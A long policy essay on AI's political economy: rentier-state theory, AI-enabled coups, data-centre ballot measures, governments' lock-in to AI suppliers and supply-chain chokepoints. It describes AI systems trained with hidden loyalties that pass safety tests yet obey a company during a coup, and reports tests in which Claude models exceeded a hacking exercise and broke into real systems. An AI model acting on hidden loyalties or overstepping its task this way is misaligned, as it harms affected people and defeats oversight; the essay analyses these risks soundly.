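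Eibl and Hertog think rulers share the money when they fear a revolt. If so, Drago and Laine go too far when they treat lost tax revenue as enough to make a state neglect its people, because Oman's rulers didn't need tax revenue either, yet they shared the money. But if Eibl and Hertog are right, automated policing is also more dangerous, since it would remove the fear that made Oman's rulers generous. Drago and Laine use this point to argue that threats of revolt won't protect people in an automated dictatorship. Even while the generosity lasts, it gives people no more control than Orvany's monthly payment does.

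### How AI income differs from oil income

Drago and Laine expect the "intelligence curse" to be stronger than the curse of oil. Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries and the workers for them because oil runs out, whereas AI doesn't run out and keeps improving. An oil state also needs people to run its ministries and army, but AI could eventually do that work in addition to bringing in revenue.

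Unlike a typical rentier state, a state funded by AI might still need a healthy domestic economy. In the usual definition of a rentier state, the money comes from foreigners, so the government can collect it even if the rest of the economy has collapsed. AI companies may sell much of their output to businesses at home, and those businesses need working courts, roads and power lines. Drago and Laine reply that companies and governments could increasingly trade with one another and leave ordinary people out. That is possible, but only with almost complete automation, which would also make people unnecessary as workers. Until then, a government that ruined its domestic economy would also reduce its income from AI.

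AI companies may also be harder than oil companies for a government to control. Governments were able to take over the oil industry in the 1970s partly because oilfields can't move abroad, whereas an AI company can shift profits and build its next data centre in another country. Andersen and Ross's history suggests that who keeps the profits matters a great deal. If the government captures them, it can ignore its citizens. If the companies keep them, the government stays short of money and still needs taxpayers, but the companies gain more power over it. Neither outcome helps the public much unless voters can decide how the government uses its share.

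### Seizing power with an obedient workforce

Citizens could also lose control much faster. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. A coup normally needs many helpers, and any of them can refuse or reveal the plan. AI that could do the helpers' jobs would remove that obstacle.

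A coup that relies on AI needs systems that can do most of the work of soldiers, officials, hackers and strategists. The systems also have to obey the plotters, and everyone else must lack the means to stop them. A head of government might meet these conditions openly, by replacing staff with AI systems that obey only the leader. The head of an AI company might secretly train systems that the army later buys to obey the company. Military robots could then pass every safety test and still follow the company's orders on the day of the coup. A group with sole access to the most capable AI might instead use it to design weapons, break into computers and outmanoeuvre opponents until nobody could resist.

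These conditions are hard to meet. AI can't yet staff an army, and a government that wanted robot soldiers would have to build them in large numbers, which would be hard to hide. Rival companies with similar models would also make it difficult for one group to keep a decisive advantage. But gradual automation makes a coup easier, because each police officer or clerk replaced by software is one fewer person who can refuse to take part. An army could automate for good reasons and still leave the next president with forces that never disobey.

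Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to write and enforce rules that bar anyone, including their own executives, from using their systems for a coup. They also want independent audits for hidden loyalties, and for several separate institutions to have access to the strongest systems. They say governments should set rules for their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

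Some of these measures would try to give machines a soldier's ability to refuse orders. Good training isn't enough for this, because anyone who can retrain a system can make it stop refusing. Requiring several people who don't answer to the same boss to approve any retraining would make this harder. The measures also carry risks. Giving more institutions access to dangerous abilities creates more chances to misuse or steal them, and a military system that refuses illegal orders might wrongly refuse a legal one in a war.

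It is very hard to say how likely any of this is. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions under human-level AI as a "tail risk", an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

### Voters against data centres

For now, people can use ordinary politics to obstruct the AI industry. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that voters chose restrictions or bans in all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five other Ohio towns approved outright bans. Of Ohioans polled the month before, 71% favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

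Voters were angry about utility bills and pollution, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). Some also objected to how governments were spending public money. A Texas organiser quoted in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) said rural voters had noticed that the people closing their schools were "also giving billions to data centers". Drago and Laine predict that governments will do something close to this, but here voters noticed and punished it. Texas elected a governor who had called for a moratorium on building data centres and a senator who wants to end the state's sales-tax exemption for them. The exemption may cost about $3.3 billion.

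The votes support Jedlička's objection that people will organise before they lose their influence. They also show that a rich industry can lose badly when it needs local permission for land, water and electricity. But the measures were local, some in Illinois were only advisory, and a company that loses in one town can try another. Most of the voters also lived in places that could manage without the property tax that data centres bring. A town that already relied on a data centre for a quarter of its budget, as Orvany relies on its AI companies, would find it much harder to vote no.

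## How governments come to depend on AI they cannot govern

A government that replaces clerks and police with AI depends less on its own people, but it may come to depend on the company or country that supplies the AI. This can happen without any minister choosing it, because each purchase can make sense by itself even as leaving the supplier becomes harder.

### How a tax office loses its way back

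Belmora, the invented country whose public services run on a foreign company's model, could have become this dependent in about ten years. Suppose its tax office starts by using the model for one job, deciding which expense claims need a closer look. The model works faster than the forty inspectors who used to do this, and it makes fewer mistakes. At this stage, the office could give the job back to inspectors within weeks. An auditor should ask for the office's exit plan, which covers who would do the job without the model, how long the change would take and what it would cost. The lack of a plan suggests that the office signed the contract without considering how it would stop using the model.

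Over the next few years, inspectors retire or change jobs, and the office has no reason to replace them. Those who stay mostly approve what the model suggests, so they get little practice at judging claims themselves. An auditor could test the remaining staff on a hundred old claims and count how many of them can still handle the work without the model. If that number has fallen from forty to three, the exit plan no longer works. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems. Few countries can develop a leading model, but Belmora has now lost much of its capacity to understand the one it uses.

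Meanwhile, other institutions build on the model. The benefits agency uses the tax office's risk scores to check incomes, and the courts use them to set fines. Replacing the model now means changing software in three places, and the tax office may not know about all of them. A missing or outdated list of everything that relies on the model is a warning sign, and such a list is easier to keep from the start than to compile later. Rich countries can lack one too. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told US agencies to stop using Claude and Anthropic's other products. Three days later, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

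By this stage Belmora can't test the model properly either, even though testing doesn't require seeing inside it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it, by giving it prompts that resemble real work and comparing its answers with those of people and other models. A tax office could do something similar, but it would need people who know the right answers, and Belmora's have retired. A test designed by the supplier is a poor substitute, so an auditor should ask when the office last ran its own, who picked the cases, and whether the office has ever rejected a new version of the model.

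The supplier can now change its price, its terms or the model's behaviour, and Belmora has to accept the change. A series of contract amendments that all favour the supplier is a bad sign. Changes in behaviour are harder to spot because they may not appear in any contract. The office could keep a few thousand settled claims and run them through the model after every update. If the model used to flag 4% of them and now flags 7%, the office should find out why before using the new version on anyone's taxes.

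### What it costs to be unable to leave

Economists call this situation a hold-up problem. One side has spent money or changed its habits to suit a particular deal, and leaving would be expensive for it, so the other side can demand better terms.

As an illustration, suppose that leaving the supplier would cost Belmora's tax office 60 million, for new software, retraining and a period of running two systems at once. The office plans five years ahead, and a rival offers the same service at the old price. If the supplier raises its price by 10 million a year, staying costs an extra 50 million over five years, which is less than 60 million, so the office stays. The most it will accept is

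$$\text{largest annual price rise} = \frac{\text{cost of leaving}}{\text{years in the planning horizon}} = \frac{60}{5} = 12 \text{ million}$$

This ignores interest. If the office discounts future payments at 5% a year, the limit rises to almost 14 million, because later payments count for less. The cost of leaving and the planning horizon matter much more:

| Belmora's position | Cost of leaving (millions) | Years ahead | Largest annual price rise (millions) |
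|---|---|---|---|
| Only the expense claims use the model | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Three institutions rely on it | 60 | 5 | 12 |
| As above, but the minister looks no further than the next election | 60 | 2 | 30 |
| Three institutions rely on it, but a second supplier is ready to take over | 20 | 5 | 4 |

A minister who cares only about the next two years is easier to overcharge, because leaving the supplier costs money now and pays off later. The last row also shows what it is worth to have a second supplier ready. If the first supplier would otherwise charge as much as it could, Belmora could spend up to 8 million a year on the backup and still save money.

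A supplier may well charge less than the limit, since overcharging one government would deter others, and a long contract can fix the price. But it can also ask for things other than money, such as permission to train its models on tax records. The office will accept any demand that harms it by less than 12 million a year.

The calculation no longer holds if the supplier withdraws altogether. Belmora then has to pay the 60 million anyway, and has no working system until it finishes the replacement.

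### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Control over a model that a government relies on could rest with the company that supplies it, that company's home government, or the model itself, if it pursues aims that nobody chose. The government needs different protection against each. A good contract may restrain the company, but it won't stop a foreign government from giving the company orders, and it won't help much if the model does things nobody asked for.

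The fight over these powers documented in the most detail took place in the United States, where the government was both Anthropic's customer and its home government. The US military has used a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security work since March 2025. The terms of use barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

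On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to concede. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from military business, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The Pentagon was thus threatening to treat Claude as either dangerous or essential. Anthropic refused, and the president then issued his order, which gave the Pentagon and similar agencies up to six months to remove the company's products.

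The Pentagon argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, but the district court in California found undisputed evidence that it couldn't. Once a model is running on military systems, Anthropic can't see what people ask it, alter it or switch it off. The company had no technical way to enforce even its own two restrictions. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 27 August the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

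In a separate case under a different law, a federal appeals court in Washington then took the other side. It upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that one judge in the majority had called the model "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May, while the dissenting judge called the Pentagon's decision "a spectacular overreach". Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably grant one.

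The Pentagon has a reasonable argument even if Anthropic could never sabotage anything. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military can't plan properly if a supplier it relies on reserves the right to restrict lawful uses. Many governments would agree, since voters can remove a minister but not a foreign company's board. But the restriction on surveillance would also have protected Americans from their own government, so limiting a supplier's power may remove a check on the state.

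Belmora is in a much weaker position than the Pentagon. Its model runs on the supplier's computers, so the supplier can change it or switch it off. Running a copy on its own computers would prevent that, but the supplier could still withhold the next version. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors. If Belmora's other options are also American, changing supplier protects it from one company's decisions but not from the US government's. Belmora also has no equivalent of the Defense Production Act to use against a foreign company.

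### Orders from the supplier's government

A company may have to drop a customer it wants to keep. Anthropic had to in June 2026, when it took two models offline to comply with the US licensing order, as Axios' *Scoop* reported.

An earlier case involving email shows that the problem is older than AI. The United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in February 2025. That May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email account and that he had switched to a Swiss provider. Many Europeans took this as proof that Washington could shut down an international court's computers. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection, and that it had never stopped or suspended services to the court itself. On either account, a court official lost a service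 after a decision in Washington. But only one person lost access, so the case is weak evidence about what would happen to a whole ministry.

Microsoft and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, have since tried to reassure European customers by promising to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, interpret these promises as an implicit admission that the services are still subject to US law. A court challenge might succeed, but a hospital would need its software to keep working until the court ruled.

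### Models that do things nobody asked for

There is much less evidence that an AI system could itself take power away from a government, and the evidence from 2026 comes mostly from tests.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had turned on internet access, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and did things that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

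Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other occasions on which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic missed one of the four cases when it first searched its records. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames its own operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

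In the UK test, people had given the model its goal, and it pursued that goal in ways they hadn't approved. That is worrying, but it is weaker evidence than if the model had pursued a goal of its own. These were also hacking tests without the usual safeguards, so they don't show how often a model would misbehave in a tax office. The most plausible problem there is fairly mundane. A model told to reduce unpaid tax might start rejecting honest claims because that improves its figures, and Belmora has few people left who would notice.

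In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), outside reviewers from METR, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. They thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of their training or safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If limited ability is the main protection, it will weaken as the models improve.

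In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models speeding up AI research was low, but thinks they may already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

These reviews also show how hard it is for a customer to check a supplier's claims. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic kept most of the evidence METR found most informative out of the published version, saying the evidence could help other developers. Belmora's auditors would have to rely on the published evidence, but they could still test how the model handles Belmoran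 tax claims, which METR has no reason to do.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania seemed to go further in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed an AI system called Diella to the cabinet. Rama said it would oversee all public procurement and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

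Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helps people apply for government services online. Alfapress' *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest* explains that this replaced a system in which people paid bribes for documents and appointments. In August 2026, Diella's role in judging tenders was still only planned.

By then, the agency that developed Diella was under investigation. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Whether or not the accusation is true, it points to a weakness in Rama's promise, because the people who manage the software can still take bribes. If Diella ever scores bids, a corrupt official who could adjust the scoring could rig a tender without having to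 bribe a whole committee. An auditor from outside the agency should be able to see every change to the scoring rules and who made it.

### Sovereignty for sale

Many governments already worry about relying on foreign AI, and the companies they rely on now sell products to address that worry. In a July 2026 Stanford brief, Meinhardt and colleagues examined the products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI market as "sovereign" AI. They found that the products give countries more control over their data and computing, but "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence" on the sellers.

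OpenAI had 18 national initiatives under way in June 2026. About half involved Stargate, its programme for building data centres, and six were purely about education. Partner countries can adapt the models to their languages and needs, but they can't inspect or modify the underlying systems. OpenAI can also shelve a project, as it did with Stargate in the United Kingdom. Nvidia offers countries much more ownership, and has led or supported AI data centres in 25 of them. But a country that later wanted another company's chips would have to rewrite a lot of code, which would be expensive even if it owned all the machines.

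US cloud companies sell services with different degrees of separation from their own operations. In the lightest version, the US company runs everything, but the customer can hold the encryption keys, which keeps the company from reading the data. In a stronger version, a local business runs the service. In France, S3NS does this with Google's technology and Bleu with Microsoft's. The strongest version runs on separate machines with no connection to the US company's worldwide network, and sometimes none to the internet.

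Buyers need to know which danger each safeguard protects against. If Belmora held its own encryption keys, the supplier couldn't read its tax records but could still stop the service. A disconnected system could keep running after a foreign order to shut it off, although Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how isolated some of these systems are. If the software still comes from the same company, these safeguards do little to reduce the 60 million it would cost to leave.

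In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare these deals to the concessions that gave American and British companies exclusive rights to oil in the Middle East. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because oil companies came to buy a resource while AI companies say they are bringing one. But AI companies may take something too. Meinhardt and colleagues say Iceland traded data for access in a partnership to preserve its language. Yew and colleagues want governments to measure how much technology such deals actually transfer. Belmora, for example, could count the local engineers who can run the system without calling the supplier.

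### When dependence is still a good deal

For a poor country, a foreign model may be far better than anything it could build. Albanians who no longer have to bribe someone for a document are better off, even if a foreign company helped make the software. Meinhardt and colleagues found that many of the "sovereign" projects gave local developers their first access to advanced chips. Quartz reports that the big cloud companies can supply computing capacity faster and more cheaply than governments starting from scratch, partly because they can bargain with Nvidia. James Landay, who co-wrote the Stanford brief, says in Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) that these products meet "a real and urgent need", but he compares leaving them to changing cable companies, only much worse. He advises managing dependence rather than trying to eliminate it.

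Suppose that, after paying the original price, Belmora gains 40 million a year more from the foreign model than it would from the best system it could build. Even if the supplier raised its price by the full 12 million, Belmora would still be 28 million a year better off, so the risk of a price rise is a poor reason to refuse the model.

The danger of losing it is a better one. Suppose a sudden withdrawal would cost 280 million: 60 million for a replacement and 220 million in uncollected tax in the meantime. Belmora would then gain from the deal on average only if the yearly chance of withdrawal was below about 10%. It has little influence over decisions in a foreign capital, but it can reduce the 220 million by keeping some inspectors in practice. If that cost 3 million a year and halved the uncollected tax, the deal would be worthwhile up to a yearly risk of almost 15%.

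## Who controls each layer of the AI supply chain

Belmora's supplier has power over it because Belmora has no equally good alternative. But the supplier runs its model on chips it can't make, and the chipmaker needs machines and minerals from other countries. How much pressure each of them can apply depends largely on how hard it would be to replace.

### How trade gives one country power over another

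The economist Albert Hirschman set out the basic idea in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Two countries can both gain from trade even if one needs it far more than the other. Suppose a small country sends half its exports to a large neighbour, and those goods make up 1% of the neighbour's imports. If the trade stopped, the small country would lose half its export income, while the neighbour would have to replace 1% of its imports. The neighbour can therefore ask for political favours in return for continuing to trade. It may not have to ask, because the small country's exporters will press their own government to stay on good terms.

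The economists Ernest Liu and David Yang tested Hirschman's predictions with modern data. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest (Harvard Gazette, *When global trade is about more than money*, 2025). Size alone is therefore a poor guide to how much pressure a country can apply. Their finding is about trade in general, but in AI the United States sells several things that are very hard to replace.

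Hirschman's idea fits pairs of countries best. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) is instead about networks where most traffic passes through a few hubs. One of its examples is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did by 2016. The banks that founded it wanted something faster and safer than telegrams, and some also feared having to rely on a rival system owned by a New York bank. Each new member made SWIFT harder to avoid, although the founders weren't trying to build a weapon.

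A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Either requires laws that let the government give the necessary orders. The United States and its allies could do both with bank messages, as long as they agreed with one another. On the internet, the United States could watch but had no domestic institutions for demanding that other states be cut off. The licensing order of June 2026 suggests that it does have the power to demand this for AI models.

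Some political scientists, including Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, expected these imbalances to shrink as other countries built their own hubs. Farrell and Newman think existing hubs grow stronger in the short to medium term, because a rival has to persuade many users to move at once. But when a country uses a choke-point, or is able to, others have a reason to get around it. For example, Germany tried to develop wireless when Britain dominated undersea telegraph cables before the First World War.

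### A test for choke-points

In judging a choke-point, the IMF (2026) looks at the controlling country's share of supply in the economy it is targeting, which may differ from its share of the world market. For a threat to cut off supply to work well, five things should be true:

1. So few companies supply the input that the others couldn't make up the loss.
2. One government, or a group of governments that act together, has authority over those companies.
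3. No close substitute exists.
4. The government can detect evasion, such as resale through a third country.
5. Finding a new supply would take longer than the victim's stocks would last.

The holder's share of the market matters more as it approaches 100%. If a holder that provides a share *s* of what a group of buyers uses stops selling to them, and they want to keep using as much as before, then

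$$\text{growth needed from other suppliers} = \frac{s}{1-s}$$

If a holder has a 50% share, the other suppliers have to grow by 100% to replace it. At 80% they have to grow by 400%, and at 95% by 1,900%. Buyers can therefore reduce a holder's power a lot without abandoning it. Moving just 15% of their purchases elsewhere, which lowers the holder's share from 95% to 80%, cuts the growth the other suppliers need to about a fifth.

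A stockpile delays shortages when supply is cut. Suppose a Belmoran factory keeps a six-month stock of a mineral and would need three years to find another source. If it loses its whole supply, it will go without the mineral for two and a half years. If it loses only 60% of its supply, the stock will last ten months.

The layers of the AI supply chain differ more on this part of the test than they do in market share. A data centre can keep using its chips for years after the manufacturer stops selling to it. Customers can't stockpile a rented model, so they have to stop using it the day they lose access.

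### Minerals

China's control over minerals comes more from refining than from mining. It mines about 60% of the world's magnet rare earths, refines more than 90% of them and makes almost 95% of the permanent magnets, according to the International Energy Agency's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*. By the formula above, if China stopped supplying these materials, other countries would need to increase mining by up to 150%, refining by up to 900% and magnet production by up to 1,900%. These are upper limits because China uses much of its own output.

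Rare earths are an extreme case, but China is also the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals that the IEA studied, with an average share of 70%. Enlit World reports that export restrictions already cover several minerals that chipmakers need, including gallium and germanium.

Gallium costs about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much, according to the IEA. This suggests that China's export restrictions are hard to evade, because otherwise traders would buy gallium in China and sell it in Europe until the gap closed.

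Other countries could refine more minerals, but they would have to rebuild a network of suppliers as well as a few plants. The IEA finds that new projects, such as those producing gallium pure enough for chips, take longer and cost more where those suppliers are missing.

### Machines, factories and memory

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. This is probably the clearest choke-point in the supply chain. A chipmaker that owns the machines can keep using them, but it needs spare parts and service engineers. Marciniak adds that a factory needs a complete production line, including machines for etching, cleaning and inspection from American companies such as Applied Materials and from Japan's Tokyo Electron. A country that obtained the lithography machines could still be unable to make advanced chips without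 the other equipment.

Taiwan's TSMC uses these machines to make many of the advanced processors that other companies design. Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, but before a customer could switch to either, engineers would have to adapt the design to that company's manufacturing process, and the company would need enough spare capacity.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed close to the processor so that data can move quickly between them. The three major suppliers are SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. If either government alone blocked sales, buyers would still have at least one supplier, but perhaps not enough memory.

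Some of the least visible suppliers are also hard to replace. Some chips require as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD work that Marciniak cites. Japanese companies such as JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo are important suppliers of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits. A chipmaker must test a new supplier's photoresist at length before using it in production.

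### Designs, clouds, models and people

In 2023, Nvidia had 92% of the market for data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), the main type of AI chip, according to the World Bank's *Compute*. That share excludes the AI chips that Google and Amazon design, which aren't GPUs, so Nvidia is easier to avoid than the figure suggests. Many developers stay with Nvidia, though, because they have written their software for its CUDA programming tools. All these chip designers rely on specialised design software, whose main suppliers are Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. Marciniak considers this software difficult to replace because chipmakers have to approve it together with the factory process and the libraries of ready-made circuits.

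Amazon, Microsoft and Google have two-thirds of the cloud computing market. A customer who has a dispute with one can move to another, but all three have to obey US law. The largest European public cloud company, France's OVHcloud, had revenue of about $1 billion in 2024, compared with $117 billion for Amazon's cloud business. China's Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent offer a larger alternative than OVHcloud, but customers who moved to them would depend on China instead of the US.

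American and Chinese organisations also release most frontier models. Models look like a weaker choke-point than lithography because several companies make good ones and customers can fall back on open-weight models. However, a supplier can cut off access faster at this layer than at any other.

Skilled people are also concentrated, with the United States as the main hub, according to *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). High pay and access to compute draw them there. No government can cut off the supply of researchers the way it can block machine exports, because researchers can move abroad and take most of what they know with them. A poorer country is more likely to lose experts because they accept better offers abroad than because another government imposes an embargo.

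The table compares these layers. The replacement times are rough judgements, because nobody has yet had to replace most of these suppliers completely.

| Layer | Main holders | Who depends on them | Time to replace | What limits their power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined minerals | China, over 90% for magnet rare earths | Makers of chips, magnets and electronics | Several years | Buyers can stockpile |
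| Most advanced lithography | ASML, 100% | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Ten years or more | Machines already sold keep working |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC, ahead of Samsung and Intel | Nvidia and other chip designers | Five years or more | TSMC needs its foreign customers |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | AI chip designers | Several years | The suppliers answer to two governments |
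| AI chip design | Nvidia, 92% of data-centre GPUs in 2023 | Cloud companies, model developers | One to three years | Rival chips exist |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, two-thirds | Businesses and governments that rent computing | Months to switch, years to build | Chinese and local companies also rent out computers |
| Frontier models | US and Chinese developers, 90% of 2025 releases | Nearly every other country | Weeks to months | Customers can use open-weight models |
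| Skilled people | The United States is the main hub | Developers, chipmakers, governments | Five to ten years of training | People can move |

Only advanced lithography comes close to meeting all five conditions, and even there the victim keeps its old machines.

### Counting the world's AI computers

Companies guard information about how many chips they have and where, so researchers have had to rely on indirect evidence. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, used cloud companies' websites to list every "cloud region" that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei or Tencent offered to customers in October 2023. A cloud region is a cluster of connected data centres near a named city. The paper then checked which of five Nvidia chips customers could rent in each region.

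They found 187 regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong and Taiwan separately. Only 101 of those regions, in 30 countries, offered any of the five chips. (A later Oxford count found 32 countries with AI computing.) China had 27 of the 101 and the United States had 22, together almost as many as all other countries combined. But the American regions had much better chips. Nvidia's newest, the H100, was available in nine regions, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

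Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted countries into three classes:

- The "Compute North" has chips powerful enough to be useful for training AI models. It consists of 17 countries, including the United States and China.
- The "Compute South" has only older chips, which are better suited to inference. It consists of 13 countries.
- The "Compute Desert" has no AI chips in any of the six companies' regions. It includes most of the world's countries.

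These labels don't account for chip manufacturing or for all of a country's computing power. Taiwan falls in the Compute South because its one region offered only an older chip, even though TSMC makes many of the world's most advanced processors. Finland falls in the Compute Desert, although it hosts LUMI, a European supercomputer with 11,912 AI-capable chips. The researchers left out government supercomputers, companies' private clusters and Google's own chips. They also gave a region with a handful of chips the same weight as one with tens of thousands. The people they interviewed thought American regions generally had more chips of any given type, so counting chips would probably show a wider gap.

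The census covers only six companies, all US or Chinese, so it can't show what share of the world's AI computing US and Chinese companies run. But the researchers say these six have the great majority of the public cloud market, worldwide and in each region. A country can therefore be in the Compute North even if foreign companies own all the computers that qualify it.

The World Bank measured the electrical capacity of co-location data centres, where companies rent space for their own machines. As of June 2025, high-income countries had 77% of it, upper-middle-income countries 18%, lower-middle-income countries 5% and low-income countries less than 0.1%. Low-income countries have 9% of the world's people and produce 0.3% of its output, so their share of capacity is small even relative to their share of output. These data centres also store bank records and run websites, and the figures leave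 out the huge sites technology companies build for themselves. The figures therefore reflect digital infrastructure in general, and may understate how concentrated AI computing is.

### Whether a country can rent what it lacks

The World Bank calls computing "highly tradable across borders", which makes the uneven distribution of data centres less alarming. A company in Nairobi can rent chips in Virginia or send questions to a model there without a data centre nearby. Distance matters for some uses, such as a voice assistant that has to answer immediately, but much less for training. Experts told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that developers could usually send training to the United States without losing much performance. A small country might waste a lot of money by building a data centre that stands half empty.

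Countries rent a great deal of computing from abroad, mostly from the United States. Using companies' annual reports, the World Bank estimates that the United States supplied 87% of the world's cloud exports each year from 2016 to 2021, while China's share rose from 1% to 6%. US cloud exports were $8.3 billion in 2023, according to more recent trade statistics. That equals only 4% of the three big American providers' revenue, so the 87% is better evidence of American dominance than of how much computing crosses borders.

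Renting hasn't closed the gap for poorer countries. High-income countries bought 84% of US cloud exports in 2023, and the share going to low-income countries rounds to zero. Low- and middle-income countries other than China produce about a quarter of the world's output outside the United States, but they bought only about 14% of these exports. France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which have plenty of data centres, together bought about as much as the whole developing world. One reason is price. The World Bank found that a virtual machine with Nvidia's H100 cost $98 an hour on Amazon's cloud, or about $860,000 for a year of continuous use. Most people who use AI don't rent a whole machine but use a finished service such as ChatGPT, and the export figures are of little use for estimating how many of them live in poor countries.

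The World Bank is right that a country without data centres can still have AI, but Lehdonvirta and colleagues focus on who can make rules for it. A government with training computers on its territory could require developers to submit their data for an audit before they train a model there. A government whose companies rent computers abroad depends on another country's rules, which may not suit it. It also gives up some privacy, because US law allows police and prosecutors to demand data from American companies wherever the data centre is. This is close to Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect.

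The United Arab Emirates had no AI chips in any of its three cloud regions in the 2023 census. It has since planned Stargate UAE, a multi-gigawatt AI campus, using its own money and energy. But Tanner and colleagues point out that it relies on American companies to supply the chips and models and to run the systems. The project would take the country out of the Compute Desert but leave it dependent on the same suppliers.

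The American lead in AI data centres may not last. If American data centres get new chips first, other countries should catch up as supplies spread. But if cloud companies keep building in the United States because their customers and largest clusters are already there, the gap could persist for decades. One census can't show which explanation is right, since both predict a large American lead in 2023.

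### What the producers need from everyone else

No single country controls the whole chain. Nvidia designs its chips in California but relies on TSMC in Taiwan, and on Korean companies for much of its memory. TSMC relies on ASML, which makes its light sources in San Diego and gets its mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. All of them use materials that China refines.

Tanner and colleagues therefore conclude that almost no country could control every layer. Brookings, which published their report, discloses donations from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC, all of which could lose business if governments tried to do so. The conclusion is still hard to dispute, because the United States would need to build its own equivalents of ASML and TSMC. Tanner and colleagues rate China as a leader in every layer and the United States as a leader in all but physical inputs such as minerals. But a country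 can lead in a layer and still depend on others for it. They count China as a leader in computing hardware because it designs chips, but it would still need foreign machines to print the most advanced ones.

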